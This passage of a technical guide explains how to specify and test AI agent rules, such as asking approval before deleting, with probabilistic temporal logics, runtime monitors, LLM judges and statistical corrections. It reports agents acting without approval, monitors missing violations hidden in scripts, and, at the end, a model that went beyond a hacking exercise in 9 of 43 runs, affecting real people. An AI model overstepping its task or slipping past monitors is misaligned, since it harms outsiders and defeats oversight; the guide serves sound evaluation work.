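PCTL has state formulas and path formulas. A state formula is an atomic proposition, a Boolean combination of state formulas, or a probability bound on a path formula, such as P≥0.8[...]. A path formula is a single "next" or "until", possibly with a step limit, applied to state formulas. Every temporal operator must therefore be directly inside a probability operator, and one temporal operator can appear inside another only if it has its own P. P[F ...] and P[G ...] are allowed because F is a special case of "until" and a bound on G can be rewritten as a bound on F applied to the negated formula.

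PCTL can express one reading of "whenever a deletion is pending, the agent will ask within two turns with probability 0.8". Let *pending* be true at the step where a deletion starts to wait for approval, and suppose for now that each turn is one step. The probability can go outside the temporal formula or inside it:

- Outside: P≥0.8[G(*pending* → F≤2 *ask*)]
- Inside: P≥1[G(*pending* → P≥0.8[F≤2 *ask*])]

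The outside version holds if, in at least 80% of runs, the agent asks in time about every pending deletion. The inside version holds if, at every pending deletion the agent can reach, it has at least an 80% chance of asking in time. Suppose each run has three pending deletions, and the agent asks in time about each with probability 0.9, whatever happened before. Then the inside version holds, but the outside version fails because the agent asks in time about all three in only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of runs.

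The reverse can also happen, because runs without a pending deletion satisfy the outside version vacuously. If 90% of runs have no pending deletion, an agent that never asks passes the outside version but fails the inside one, which has the form that FRET uses. Neither formula implies the other, so a tester has to find out which one the requirement means. The two are equivalent when both bounds are one, because if any reachable pending deletion left a positive chance of not asking, some share of whole runs would fail too.

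An inner probability is a property of a state, and an agent's state is its whole history. P≥0.8[F≤2 *ask*] holds at a step if the agent asks within two steps in at least 80% of many continuations from that step, each starting with the conversation, files and any saved notes restored as they were. A recorded run contains only one continuation from each point, so testing the inner formula requires repeated continuations from the same point.

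The outer bound can be lower than one. For example, the formula P≥0.95[G(*pending* → P≥0.8[F≤2 *ask*])] allows up to 5% of runs to reach a pending deletion where the agent has less than an 80% chance of asking in time.

The step limit depends on how the trace records events. If each tool call is its own step and a turn can contain several calls, F≤2 may cover less than one turn. A single call can make several facts true at once. Kekatos and colleagues record all of these facts at one time point so that they do not distort the time windows.

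PCTL cannot directly express "in at least 95% of runs, the agent does nothing irreversible between a request and the user's answer". The natural formula, P≥0.95[G(*ask* → (¬*irr* W *answer*))], nests a weak until inside G without its own probability operator, which PCTL does not allow. Adding a state label often solves this. If *waiting* is true from each request until the user answers, the requirement becomes P≤0.05[F(*waiting* ∧ *irr*)], which is valid PCTL. When an agent is tested by sampling, each state already contains the history needed to compute *waiting*. In a Markov chain built by hand, the states must be split according to whether a request is open, which makes the chain larger.

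PCTL* removes the restriction and allows any mixture of temporal and probability operators. For example,

P≥0.95[G(*pending* → P≥0.8[F≤2 *ask*]) ∧ G(*delete* → F *report*)]

adds a report after every deletion to the earlier requirement, with one bound for both. PRISM's *Property specification* lists PCTL* among the logics that its property language covers, and notes that it includes both PCTL and LTL with an outer probability.

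PCTL* can bound a probability but cannot compare two probabilities or divide one by another. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) shows this with a chain that takes one of three paths, each with probability 1/3. Any PCTL* path formula picks out some of these paths, so its probability must be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The ratio of two such probabilities can be 1/2, which is not one of those values. A conditional probability is such a ratio, for example how often the agent asks among runs that contain an irreversible action. PRISM can still calculate these ratios by dividing the result of one probability query by that of another, as its page *The P operator* shows.

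### Files, payees, deadlines and amounts

In all the logics so far, *approve* is either true or false at a step, and nothing connects it to a particular file. With 12 known files, a tester can write ¬*delete*ᵢ W *approve*ᵢ for each file i and join the 12 formulas with "and". This fails when the agent can find or create files during the run. It also becomes unwieldy when approvals combine several values, since 200 payees and 1,000 possible amounts make 200,000 combinations.

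Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) has variables for objects and time limits on its operators. The rule that each deletion needs an approval for the same file within the previous 24 hours is

∀x G(*delete*(x) → O≤24h *approve*(x)).

MFOTL has no probability operator, so the tester again puts the formula inside an outer P≥0.95[...]. The evacuation rules of Kekatos and colleagues use the same features. An agent may share a casualty's record only with authority for that specific casualty and recipient. An urgent flight must launch within an hour of the casualty report, a limit that a rule about order alone could not express.

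The software that checks these formulas may not support everything the logic can express. Monitors in the DejaVu family, for instance, can test whether two values are equal but not which is larger, so they can match a payee but can't check that a payment stays within the approved amount.

Elkoussy and Perez's language, AgentLTL, enumerates values after the run instead of before it. It extracts the relevant values from the finished trace and checks a copy of the formula for each. If it extracts none, a formula that begins "for all x" holds automatically, so an extraction rule that misses a file path can hide a violation. Unusually, AgentLTL evaluates atomic propositions over the whole trace rather than at the current step. "The agent called the delete tool" is thus true at every step of a run that contains a deletion anywhere, and temporal operators around such propositions cannot express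 order. Specifying order requires built-in predicates such as Before(*approve*, *delete*). This predicate is false if either event never happens, so it fails on harmless runs, as ¬*irr* U *ask* does.

MFOTL cannot express some requirements about connections. Suppose an outsider must never be able to reach a payroll file through any chain of shared folders. Kekatos and colleagues prove that no fixed MFOTL formula can express this kind of containment for networks of every size, because a first-order formula cannot describe chains of unlimited length. For a small, fixed set of folders, the tester can list every possible chain. The list goes out of date when the agent shares another folder, unless the formula uses the current connections and the number of folders has a known limit.

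Signal temporal logic is designed for quantities that vary over time and uses comparisons between numbers in place of atomic propositions. If *spent* is the total the agent has paid so far, G[0,60](*spent* ≤ 500) requires the total to stay at or below $500 for the first 60 minutes. The logic can also give a margin, here the smallest value of 500 − *spent* during the hour. A run that reaches $480 passes by $20, while one that reaches $900 fails by $400. The margin shows how close an agent came to its limit, which a plain pass or fail does not. But the logic has no variables for payees, so it cannot require that every payment go to someone the user approved.

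### What the agent can ensure against others

Some requirements concern what the agent could guarantee whatever other people do. Probabilistic alternating-time logics treat the agent, the user and anyone else involved as players in a game. Parker, in *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*, describes one called rPATL, which names a group of players in double angle brackets. Let *bad* mark an irreversible action without earlier approval, and *done* the completion of the task. The formula

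⟨⟨*agent*, *user*⟩⟩ P≥0.95[¬*bad* U *done*]

says that the agent and the user together have a strategy that completes the task without a violation, with probability at least 0.95, even if the senders of incoming emails do their best to prevent it. With only the agent inside the brackets, the formula fails for any task that needs approval, because the user can refuse.

The software computes the value of such a game by working backwards from the goal. Where the group moves, it picks the action that gives the group the highest probability of success, and where an opponent moves, it picks the action that gives the group the lowest. This method suits conversations in which the players take turns. If an email can arrive while the agent is acting, the players choose simultaneously, and the best strategy may have to be random.

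An rPATL formula is true if a good strategy exists, but an agent built on a trained language model already has a strategy, which may not be a good one. rPATL is therefore better suited to designing permissions than to testing a finished agent. If the agent's behaviour is fixed and only the user's choices are open, the model is a Markov decision process, and the tester can search for the user behaviour that makes violations most likely. Parker lists reasoning about what players know as an open challenge, so plain rPATL cannot express a requirement such as "the agent pays only if it knows that the user has seen the invoice".

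### Comparing two conditions

A developer may want to know whether a warning in the delete tool's description reduces unapproved deletions. Zhao and colleagues asked the same kind of question when they compared different cues to an ambiguous request. Answering such a question takes more than one run, because each run includes only one of the conditions being compared.

Properties that relate several runs are called hyperproperties. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018), in *HyperPCTL*, extend PCTL so that one formula can refer to runs from different starting states. Let *warned* and *plain* mark starts with and without the warning. The claim that the warning at least halves the rate of violations is

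∀s₁ ∀s₂ ((*warned*₁ ∧ *plain*₂) → P[F *bad*₁] ≤ 0.5 · P[F *bad*₂]),

where the subscript shows which start a proposition refers to. PCTL can set a separate limit for each condition, but that is a different claim. A drop from 20% to 8% and a drop from 4% to 1% both satisfy the formula above, and no fixed pair of limits captures every such case.

The formula as written compares every warned start with every plain one, so it might compare a risky task with a harmless one. Requiring both starts to have the same task solves this, and the claim then has to hold for each task separately. A claim about the average across tasks needs a start that first draws a task at random.

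A difference in probabilities does not by itself show that the warning caused it. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour give the example of a falling barometer, which precedes storms because low air pressure causes both. If the software showed its warning only for large folders, folder size could explain the difference. A tester can avoid this problem by setting up pairs of starting states that are identical except for the warning.

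*Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* goes further with HyperPCTL*, which gives each random run a name. This makes it possible to ask whether two independent runs from the same start agree:

P over runs r₁ and r₂ of [F *bad*₁ ↔ F *bad*₂] ≥ 0.9.

An agent that commits a violation in 5% of runs satisfies this consistency requirement, since two runs agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. An agent that commits one in 95% of runs satisfies it for the same reason, so a consistency requirement cannot replace the approval rule. HyperPCTL* only compares probabilities of recorded events, so it cannot be used to determine why the agent behaved differently under the warning.

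### Meanings and missing facts

No logic defines its own atomic propositions. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 works related to formal methods for fact-checking and found a similar gap. Software routinely matches new claims to old ones and writes justifications, but nobody has defined when the output of either step is correct.

Someone must decide which of the office agent's actions *irr* covers. A deleted file may stay in a recycle bin for 30 days, a bank may be able to recall a payment within an hour, and an email can't be taken back once the recipient has read it. MFOTL can express the 30-day limit, but whether to count such a deletion as "irreversible" is a policy decision.

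"Informed consent" is harder to specify. A tester can break it into events that appear in the trace: the agent listed the files, stated that deletion was permanent, and then received a "yes". But a trace can satisfy all three conditions even if the user didn't read the list.

A formula also can't check facts that the trace doesn't contain. If no event shows whether a backup exists, no formula can distinguish a deletion with a backup from one without. In one of the evacuation simulations, the cargo field of a flight's manifest is still "cargo" and ammunition is mentioned only in the free text, so the monitor needs a separate component to read the text. Kekatos and colleagues used a fixed list of words for this and treated its results as provisional. They also found three tools that could place records in restricted locations without triggering the relevant check. In another case, a forged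 authorisation satisfied a rule because the formula was evaluated correctly on a false record.

### The weakest sufficient logic

| Kind of requirement | Example for the office agent | Weakest sufficient logic |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events, with a bound on the share of runs | A report follows every deletion in 95% of runs | LTLf under one outer probability |
| Permission still valid at the time of an action | No deletion after the user withdraws approval | Past-time LTL under one outer probability (LTLf can also express it, less directly) |
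| A chance that must hold at each point in a run | At least an 80% chance of asking at every pending deletion | PCTL |
| Such a chance combined with nested temporal operators | The same, plus a report after every deletion, under one bound | PCTL* |
| Matching objects or clock times | Approval for the same file within 24 hours | MFOTL under one outer probability (LTLf if the objects are few and known, and no clock times matter) |
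| A quantity that changes over time | Total spending stays within $500 for an hour | Signal temporal logic under one outer probability |
| A guarantee whatever others do | Agent and user can finish safely despite hostile emails | rPATL |
| A difference between two conditions | A warning halves the violation rate | HyperPCTL |
| Agreement between separate runs | Two runs of the same request agree on whether a violation occurs | HyperPCTL* |

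Weaker logics take less computation to check because the checker stores less and processes fewer combinations. A common way to check a temporal formula is to turn it into an automaton, a machine that reads the trace one step at a time and moves between a finite number of states. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) reports that, in the worst case, the number of states in a deterministic automaton can grow exponentially with the length of a past-time formula and doubly exponentially with the length of an LTLf formula. Short rules rarely come near these limits. The automaton for ¬*irr* W *ask* needs only three states: no request yet, satisfied, and violated.

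A turn cap helps testers check whether any trace could satisfy a draft formula. For LTLf, this problem is PSPACE-complete in general but NP-complete, which is believed to be easier, when trace length is bounded.

On an explicit Markov chain, a PCTL checker evaluates the innermost formulas first and solves a set of equations for each unbounded "until". For LTL with an outer probability, the checker usually has to combine the chain with an automaton first, which multiplies the number of states. An MFOTL monitor also has to store data, such as every approval from the last 24 hours. The best achievable probability of reaching a goal can be computed in polynomial time for Markov decision processes. Nobody has proved this for games, although Parker reports that the usual iterative method works well in practice.

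HyperPCTL takes even more computation to check, because its checker combines one copy of the chain for each starting state in the formula. A chain with 1,000 states grows to a million states when the formula compares two starting states, and to a billion when it compares three.

When checking a formula on sampled runs, most of the resources go to running the agent. A formula with a single outer probability operator needs one verdict from each run. A nested probability operator also needs many continuations sampled from points inside those runs, and a comparison needs runs under both conditions.

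## Judging whether a recorded run satisfies the formula

A recorded run of the office agent is a transcript of messages, tool calls and tool results. To check it against the formula, a tester converts the transcript into a list of events, labels each event with the atomic propositions true at that step, and feeds the labelled trace to a monitor. Most errors come from the events and labels, because the monitor's check is mechanical and rarely goes wrong.

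### From transcript to labelled trace

The same act can appear in a log in several forms. The office agent might delete a file with a dedicated tool, with a shell command, or as one item in a larger request. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that checks agents against written rules. The program converts every call into an event with four fields: the action, its arguments by name, whether it succeeded, and a shortened copy of the output. A tester can use the success field to set *irr* to false when a deletion failed.

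Elkoussy and Perez record only tool calls, each with its name, arguments, result and position. This is enough to check rules about the order of tools, but checking the approval rule also requires the user's messages. Kekatos and colleagues, who study simulated evacuation agents, add a timestamp, the actor, and the kind of event, which can be a user message. Their recorder sits between the agent and its tools, so the log does not depend on the agent's account of what it did.

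The approval rule fails because an earlier request is missing, which a monitor can detect only if the log is complete. Li and colleagues treat any event absent from the log as one that did not happen. If the recording software drops the message in which the agent asked, the monitor reports a violation that never occurred.

Kekatos and colleagues, who replayed public collections of recorded runs, give an example in which an agent calls search_db, read, confirm_for_deletion and delete, in that order. The labelling drops the first two calls because they match none of its rules, then marks the third as an approval and the fourth as a destructive action. The monitor finds no violation because the approval comes first. However, the third call counts as an approval only because its name contains the word "confirm", which doesn't show that any person agreed.

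### A monitor for the approval rule

The three-state monitor for ¬*irr* W *ask* starts in "no request yet".

```
                        ask
                   +------------->  SATISFIED  (no way out)
                   |
  NO REQUEST YET --+
   (stays here if  |
    neither holds) +------------->  VIOLATED   (no way out)
                     irr, but not ask
```

On run A from the first section, in which the agent asks before it deletes the folder of invoices, the monitor does the following.

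| Step | Event | True at this step | State afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user requests removal of the folder | neither | No request yet | Undecided |
| 2 | The agent lists the folder | neither | No request yet | Undecided |
| 3 | The agent asks whether to delete all 12 files | *ask* | Satisfied | Holds |
| 4 | The user approves | neither | Satisfied | Holds |
| 5 | The agent deletes the folder | *irr* | Satisfied | Holds |
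| 6 | The agent reports that it has finished | neither | Satisfied | Holds |

Nothing after step 3 can change the verdict. In run B the agent deletes the folder at step 3 without asking, and the monitor moves to "violated", which is also final. Elkoussy and Perez use the term "bad prefix" for the beginning of a run that violates the formula however the run continues. A formula such as F *report* has no bad prefix, since the agent could still report later, so their software waits until the run ends to judge such rules. A rule with a time window can fail as soon as the window has passed.

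If a run ends while the monitor is still in the "no request yet" state, ¬*irr* W *ask* holds, because the agent did nothing irreversible. If a turn limit cut the run short, the tester may prefer to leave the verdict undecided, which complicates the statistics later.

Some monitors also distinguish certain verdicts from provisional ones. Kekatos and colleagues use four values in the evacuation work to prevent a component that only estimates a text's meaning from producing a definite refusal on its own.

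The stricter rule, under which each file must be approved separately, requires one copy of the automaton per file. The software can create each copy when its file first appears in the trace, since nothing relevant to that file has happened before then. A reply of "yes, delete the folder" then has to set *approve* for all 12 files, so labelling it requires the folder's contents from step 2.

Li and colleagues reach their verdicts with a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. For a rule such as "no deletion of x without an earlier approval of x", VIGIL writes one condition for each event: if this event deletes x, some earlier event approves x. It gives the solver these conditions and the facts in the log. If the agent deleted the contracts at step 7 without an earlier approval for them, the facts contradict the condition for step 7. The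 solver returns that condition, so the tester learns which call broke the rule. An approval in the same step as the deletion doesn't count as earlier.

Different monitors tend to agree when they receive the same labels. Kekatos and colleagues checked one rule on 483 recorded chains of tool calls with four monitors: their own, a standard tool called MonPoly, a version of MonPoly with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and the independently built DejaVu. All four flagged the same 347 chains. This agreement is good evidence that the monitors evaluated the formula correctly, but any mistake in the labels would affect all four.

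### Labels from code and labels from judgment

Ordinary code can check many propositions directly from a tool call. For example, if the agent calls the payment tool with an amount of $300 and the call succeeds, a payment of $300 took place. Code can also determine whether the agent used the delete tool, which path it named, and whether that path matches one in an earlier approval.

Even these labels need checking. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools into classes by looking for words in their names. Their list of approval words included "ack", for "acknowledge", which also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. After they fixed this and a similar error with read-only tools, the monitor flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in one collection, up from 61.6%. On 54 tool names classified by hand, about 90% of the classes that the final version assigned were correct, and it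 found 84% of the classes it should have assigned. When they tried four different sortings on the same runs with the same formulas, the monitor flagged between 26.0% and 43.9% of harmless runs, depending on the sorting.

Code also can't label actions that the log doesn't record. In one of the violations that VIGIL missed, the agent ran a script called secure_archive.py, which wrote an archive and then deleted the original file. The policy required an integrity check between the two steps, but the log showed only the call to the script. The office agent could also delete a folder through a script. VIGIL recovers some of this information by extracting the files and values that commands and scripts use. When Li and colleagues switched that feature off, the share of violations VIGIL caught fell from 95.8% to 63.9%.

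Deciding whether a message asks for approval of *this* deletion usually takes judgment. "Shall I delete the 12 invoices?" clearly asks for it. "I'll tidy up the folder now" announces an action without asking, and "Is this folder still useful?" may or may not be a request. The user's reply can be just as hard to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. In one conversation, the customer asks for the total of an order, asks two questions about caffeine, and then writes "ok cool, just confirm my order". To label this as an approval, a judge has to connect it to a proposal from three turns earlier and check that the agent has not changed the order or its price since.

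The company's software had an LLM judge that scored each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. In 220 conversations it wrote 125 notes, 114 of which described faults in the confirmation step or the contents of the cart. It scored 113 of those 114 under brand voice because none of its three categories fitted. The notes did not affect the automatic pass-or-fail verdict, which depended only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed conditions. In an earlier batch, all 100 conversations passed the automatic check, but human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects. The judge had often detected the problem, so adding a question about approval and using the answer in the verdict would have helped more than a better model.

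For the office agent, a tester can narrow that question for the judge. Code finds each deletion and lists the deleted files. The judge sees that list and the messages before the deletion, and decides whether the agent asked for approval to delete those files and whether the user gave it. The monitor then checks the order of events, which it does more reliably than a language model asked for an overall opinion of the run.

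### Classes of reversibility

The label *irr* needs a rule for which actions count as irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes by their effect on the world outside the agent.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file |
| Reversible | Another action restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a file, which the agent can delete again |
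| Compensable | Nothing undoes it exactly, but a later action leaves things acceptable | Sending an email, then a correction; booking a ticket, then cancelling for a fee |
| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or it costs too much | Deleting the only copy of some data; a payment that has settled |

"Idempotent" normally means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once, and Zhai and colleagues use that as their formal condition. Deleting a file also meets this condition, so a tester should use the verbal definition in the table instead.

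The class often depends on facts that the tool call does not contain, such as whether a backup exists. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same four classes to decide how much to check each proposed action, and notes that the history reveals only part of the environment's state when an action takes effect. A $2 payment and a $20,000 payment can be equally irreversible, and *CASEL* keeps reversibility separate from the size of the consequences, which it estimates from the tool and from details such as the amount of money.

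The practical solution is to record the missing state when the action happens. For example, the test software can check whether a backup exists before each deletion and write the answer into the event. If it can't find out, the tester has to choose a default. Treating unknown cases as irreversible may fail an agent that deleted something recoverable, but the opposite default may pass one that destroyed the only copy. The tester also has to decide whether *irr* covers compensable actions such as sending emails, because requiring the agent to ask before each email will produce a very different pass rate from letting it send them freely.

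### Results on recorded agent runs

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of procedure, with 360 runs per model in each setting. The tools did simple arithmetic and always gave the same result, so the correct sequence of calls was known for every task. The software could generate the rules from that sequence, and no judge was needed. Average compliance scores ranged from 0.60 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 0.91 for Qwen3.5-397B, and every model did worst on the overall order of calls. Correct answers were poor evidence that an agent had followed the procedure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right final answer in 94.4% of runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on overall order, while Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher compliance score but got only 43.3% of answers right.

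They also compared a rule with an LLM judge on questions about software repositories. The rule required every file name, identifier and number in the answer to appear in some tool's output. The rule passed 20.9% of the answers and the judge passed 6.4%. The two agreed on 77.6% of runs, but raters who passed answers at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.09. Part of the disagreement came from refusals, which satisfy the rule automatically because they mention nothing to check.

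Missing information limited the replay study by Kekatos and colleagues. They checked five general rules, each requiring an approval before a certain class of risky action, such as deleting, paying or sending data out. The monitor flagged 71.8% of the 483 chains in STAC, a collection of harmful sequences of tool calls. In AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against hostile instructions in their data, it flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o, an older model. It also flagged 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. In the banking tasks, it flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because legitimate banking tasks also involve payments.

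In these harmless runs, the agent did make a payment without a recorded approval, so the flags are not quite monitoring errors. AgentDojo gives the agent a single user message and no later turn in which the user could approve anything, so none of its 6,899 runs contains an approval. STAC has explicit approvals in 6 of 483 chains, so the monitor could do little more than flag risky types of action. Neither collection records real times, the state of accounts and files, or which actions are reversible.

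More informative traces reduced false alarms. When a rule for the banking tasks flagged only payments to payees who had not appeared in earlier account data, its flags on harmless runs fell from 44.0% to 24.0%, but its detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The policies in τ-bench, the customer-service test, require confirmation. None of its tools has a name that suggests approval, but in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs the user gives permission in a message before the agent changes anything. To check the approval rule, a tester therefore needs a simulated user who can answer and a log with a field for the answer. Kekatos and colleagues recommend 12 fields for each event, including an identifier for the approval and the state before and after the action.

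The VIGIL evaluation is the most useful of these studies for the approval rule, because Li and colleagues labelled each run by whether it broke a stated rule. They collected 152 real runs in which an agent used documented skills, such as editing a calendar or processing a document, and labelled 72 as violations and 80 as clean. A language model translated each skill's documentation into formal rules, and the solver then checked each run against them.

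| Method | Violations caught (of 72) | Clean runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 (95.8%) | 8 (10.0%) |
| LLM judge reading the whole run (Claude Opus 4.6) | 48 (66.7%) | 5 (6.3%) |

Some of VIGIL's false flags came from errors in translating rules. One rule applied to bulk changes to a calendar, but the translation dropped the word "bulk", so the monitor flagged an agent that moved a single event. Most of the violations the judge missed were spread over several steps. On AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the violation, the two methods performed almost the same. Stronger judges have appeared since Claude Opus 4.6, so the size of the gap may have changed.

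About half of the 152 runs violated the rule, which makes the results look better than they would for an agent that seldom breaks it. If only 2% of runs violated the rule and the error rates stayed the same, about 16% of VIGIL's flags would be correct.

### Correcting the observed rate

Suppose 2% of the office agent's runs violate the formula, and an LLM judge flags 95% of those runs but also 3% of the clean ones. Out of 10,000 runs, the judge flags 190 of the 200 violations and 294 of the 9,800 clean runs. About three in five of these 484 flags are wrong, and the observed violation rate is 4.84%, more than twice the true rate.

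An error of this size can change the verdict. With this judge, any agent whose true violation rate is above about 2.2% appears to exceed a 5% limit. A different judge can err in the other direction. If it catches two-thirds of violations and flags 1% of clean runs, an agent with a true rate of 6% appears to be below the limit, at 4.9%.

If the judge's error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true rate. Let v be the true violation rate, d the detection rate (the share of violations that the judge flags), f the false-flag rate (the share of clean runs that it flags), and q the observed rate. Flags come from both kinds of run, so

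q = v·d + (1 − v)·f = f + v·(d − f).

Subtracting f and dividing by d − f gives

v = (q − f) / (d − f).

In the example, (0.0484 − 0.03) / (0.95 − 0.03) = 0.0184 / 0.92 = 0.02. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for LLM judges.

The correction formula doesn't work for a judge that flags violations and clean runs equally often, because d − f is then zero. It also doesn't help when the judge flags nothing. Zhang and colleagues point out that their ordering agent's automatic check had an observed rate of zero, so no correction based on that rate could show how many defects the check had missed.

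### The cost of not knowing the judge's error rates

In practice, the tester has to estimate d and f by having people judge some runs that the LLM has also judged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how this adds to the uncertainty. If the judge assesses n test runs, and people have identified a separate m₁ violations and m₀ clean runs, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

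[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − v)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + v²·d(1 − d)/m₁ ] / (d − f)².

The first term shrinks as the judge assesses more runs, but the other two shrink only with more human labels. Suppose the tester has 2,000 judged runs, plus 200 clean runs and 100 violations for calibration, and the error rates from the example. If d and f were known exactly, a 95% interval for the violation rate would be about 2% ± 1.0 percentage points. Estimating them widens the interval to ± 2.7 points, so the data are consistent with any violation rate from 0% to 4.7%.

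Nearly all of the extra width comes from the false-flag rate. When violations are rare, almost every run is clean, so a small error in f affects almost every run, while an error in d affects only a few. The tester should therefore use most of the human labels on clean runs. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten runs of each kind first, then dividing the remaining labels according to the judge's apparent error rates.

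An LLM judge may not be worth using for rare violations. If people judged 300 randomly chosen runs without it, the interval would be about ± 1.6 points, narrower than the one from 2,000 LLM-judged runs and 300 human labels. If the LLM judge's false-flag rate were 0.3%, its interval would be narrower, at about ± 1.0 points. As a rough guide, an LLM judge saves human labour only if it flags clean runs much less often than the agent breaks the rule.

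Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts with an estimate from the human labels and uses the judge to refine it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a version in which the estimate is the violation rate in the human-labelled runs plus λ times the difference between the judge's flag rate on the test runs and its flag rate on the labelled runs. The software chooses λ to reduce the variance. If the judge is useless, λ can be close to zero, which leaves the human estimate. In Fiedler's simulations with poor judges, this method was more stable than the Rogan–Gladen correction. However, the labelled runs must come from the same population as the test runs, so a calibration set with added violations needs further adjustment.

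A tester who only needs a pass or fail can adjust the limit instead of the estimate. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert a limit on the true rate into one on the observed rate. With the example's judge, a true limit of 5% becomes 0.03 + 0.92 × 0.05 = 7.6%. The observed rate must fall below this by a margin that covers both the sampling of runs and the estimation of d and f. With the sample sizes above and a false pass rate of 5%, the cut-off is about 5.5%, so the observed 4.84% passes. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, the cut-off would be 6.6%. Having to estimate them therefore causes more agents that deserve to pass to fail. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, every practical method did worse than a test with known error rates.

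Calibration for one agent may not carry over to another. In a case study on biology questions, Fiedler found that d − f for the same judge was 0.09 on answers from one model and 0.38 on answers from another. Using the same calibration for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better. Upgrading the office agent creates the same problem. If the new model asks for permission in less direct language, a judge calibrated on the old one may miss more of its requests, and the tester would mistake a change in phrasing for a change in behaviour.

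Calibrating each condition's scores separately can also leave errors in the comparison. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the scores of two conditions in an interactive test separately, and the estimated difference between them fell from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points. The study's main rater, a language model, put the difference at 7.0 points, so the correction moved the estimate from well above that figure to well below it.

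### Labelling errors over many steps

If the judge labels each step instead of the whole run, small error rates add up. Suppose it has a 0.5% chance at each step of wrongly reporting an unapproved deletion. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a clean 20-step run is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. In practice a judge often misreads the same phrase every time it appears, which concentrates the errors in fewer runs.

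The effect of a labelling error also depends on the proposition and the state of the monitor. In the automaton for ¬*irr* W *ask*, a false *irr* causes a violation only if it comes before the first request. A false *ask* before any violation permanently moves the monitor to "satisfied". If the judge wrongly sees a request in 0.5% of steps, and the agent deletes a folder without asking at step 20, the monitor again has a 9.5% chance of missing the violation. If the judge misses a real request, an agent that asked before deleting can fail.

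The error rates in the correction formula must therefore describe the verdict on a whole run. A tester can measure them by having people judge complete runs and comparing their verdicts with the monitor's. Rates per step, or per defect as in some of the figures for the ordering agent, don't fit the formula because its observed rate is a fraction of runs. The calibration runs should also be about as long as the test runs. If the judge has a 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging each clean step, it flags 4.9% of clean 10-step runs but 18.2% of clean 40-step runs. A tester who calibrated on the 10-step runs and tested on the 40-step runs would attribute most of that increase to the agent.

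## Defining the population of runs to sample

Let p be the probability that a run of the office agent satisfies the approval rule, ¬*irr* W *ask*. p is undefined until the tester decides which runs it covers. The same agent might satisfy the rule in 99% of runs that start with a small test folder and a patient user, but in only 85% of runs that start with a nearly full context window and a user in a hurry, so the choice of runs can determine whether the agent meets a 95% requirement.

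Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, describe the population as two random draws. The first picks a task, and the second produces a run on that task, with the rest of the set-up held fixed. If p(x) is the probability that a run on task x satisfies the formula, and w(x) is the share of runs that use task x, then

p = Σ w(x) · p(x).

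Each p(x) depends on the agent and its set-up, but the tester chooses the weights w(x).

### What the tester has to fix

A model's name alone does not identify the agent. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, counts the prompt, tools, surrounding software and retry logic as parts of the system under test. When a requirement covers whole conversations, the description of the system must include more than these parts.

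| Item | What to record | What can go wrong if it stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, not a name that the provider can point at a newer model | The provider updates the model halfway through, and the sample mixes two agents |
| System prompt | The full text, and the rule for compressing long conversations | The tests include "confirm before deleting" but the product does not |
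| Sampling settings | Temperature, reasoning effort and length limits | A colleague repeats the test at another temperature and gets a different p |
| Tools | Each tool, its permissions and safeguards, and any automatic retries | Software that silently repeats each failed run once makes an 80% agent look like a 96% one |
| Starting state | Files, accounts, backups and saved notes | Every test folder has a backup, so hardly any deletion counts as irreversible |
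| Tasks | The list or generator, and the weight of each type | Easy tasks pile up because they are cheap to write, and p rises |
| User | Who or what plays the user, with what goal, and when they approve or refuse | A simulated user who always agrees never reveals what the agent does after a refusal |
| Turn limit | The cap, and how to score a run that reaches it | Violations that tend to come late never appear |

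A test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 illustrates how much a rate can depend on these settings. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave the model a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21%), in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. The 21% estimates the rate for that set-up, so a customer whose version has the safeguards on can't use it as a forecast.

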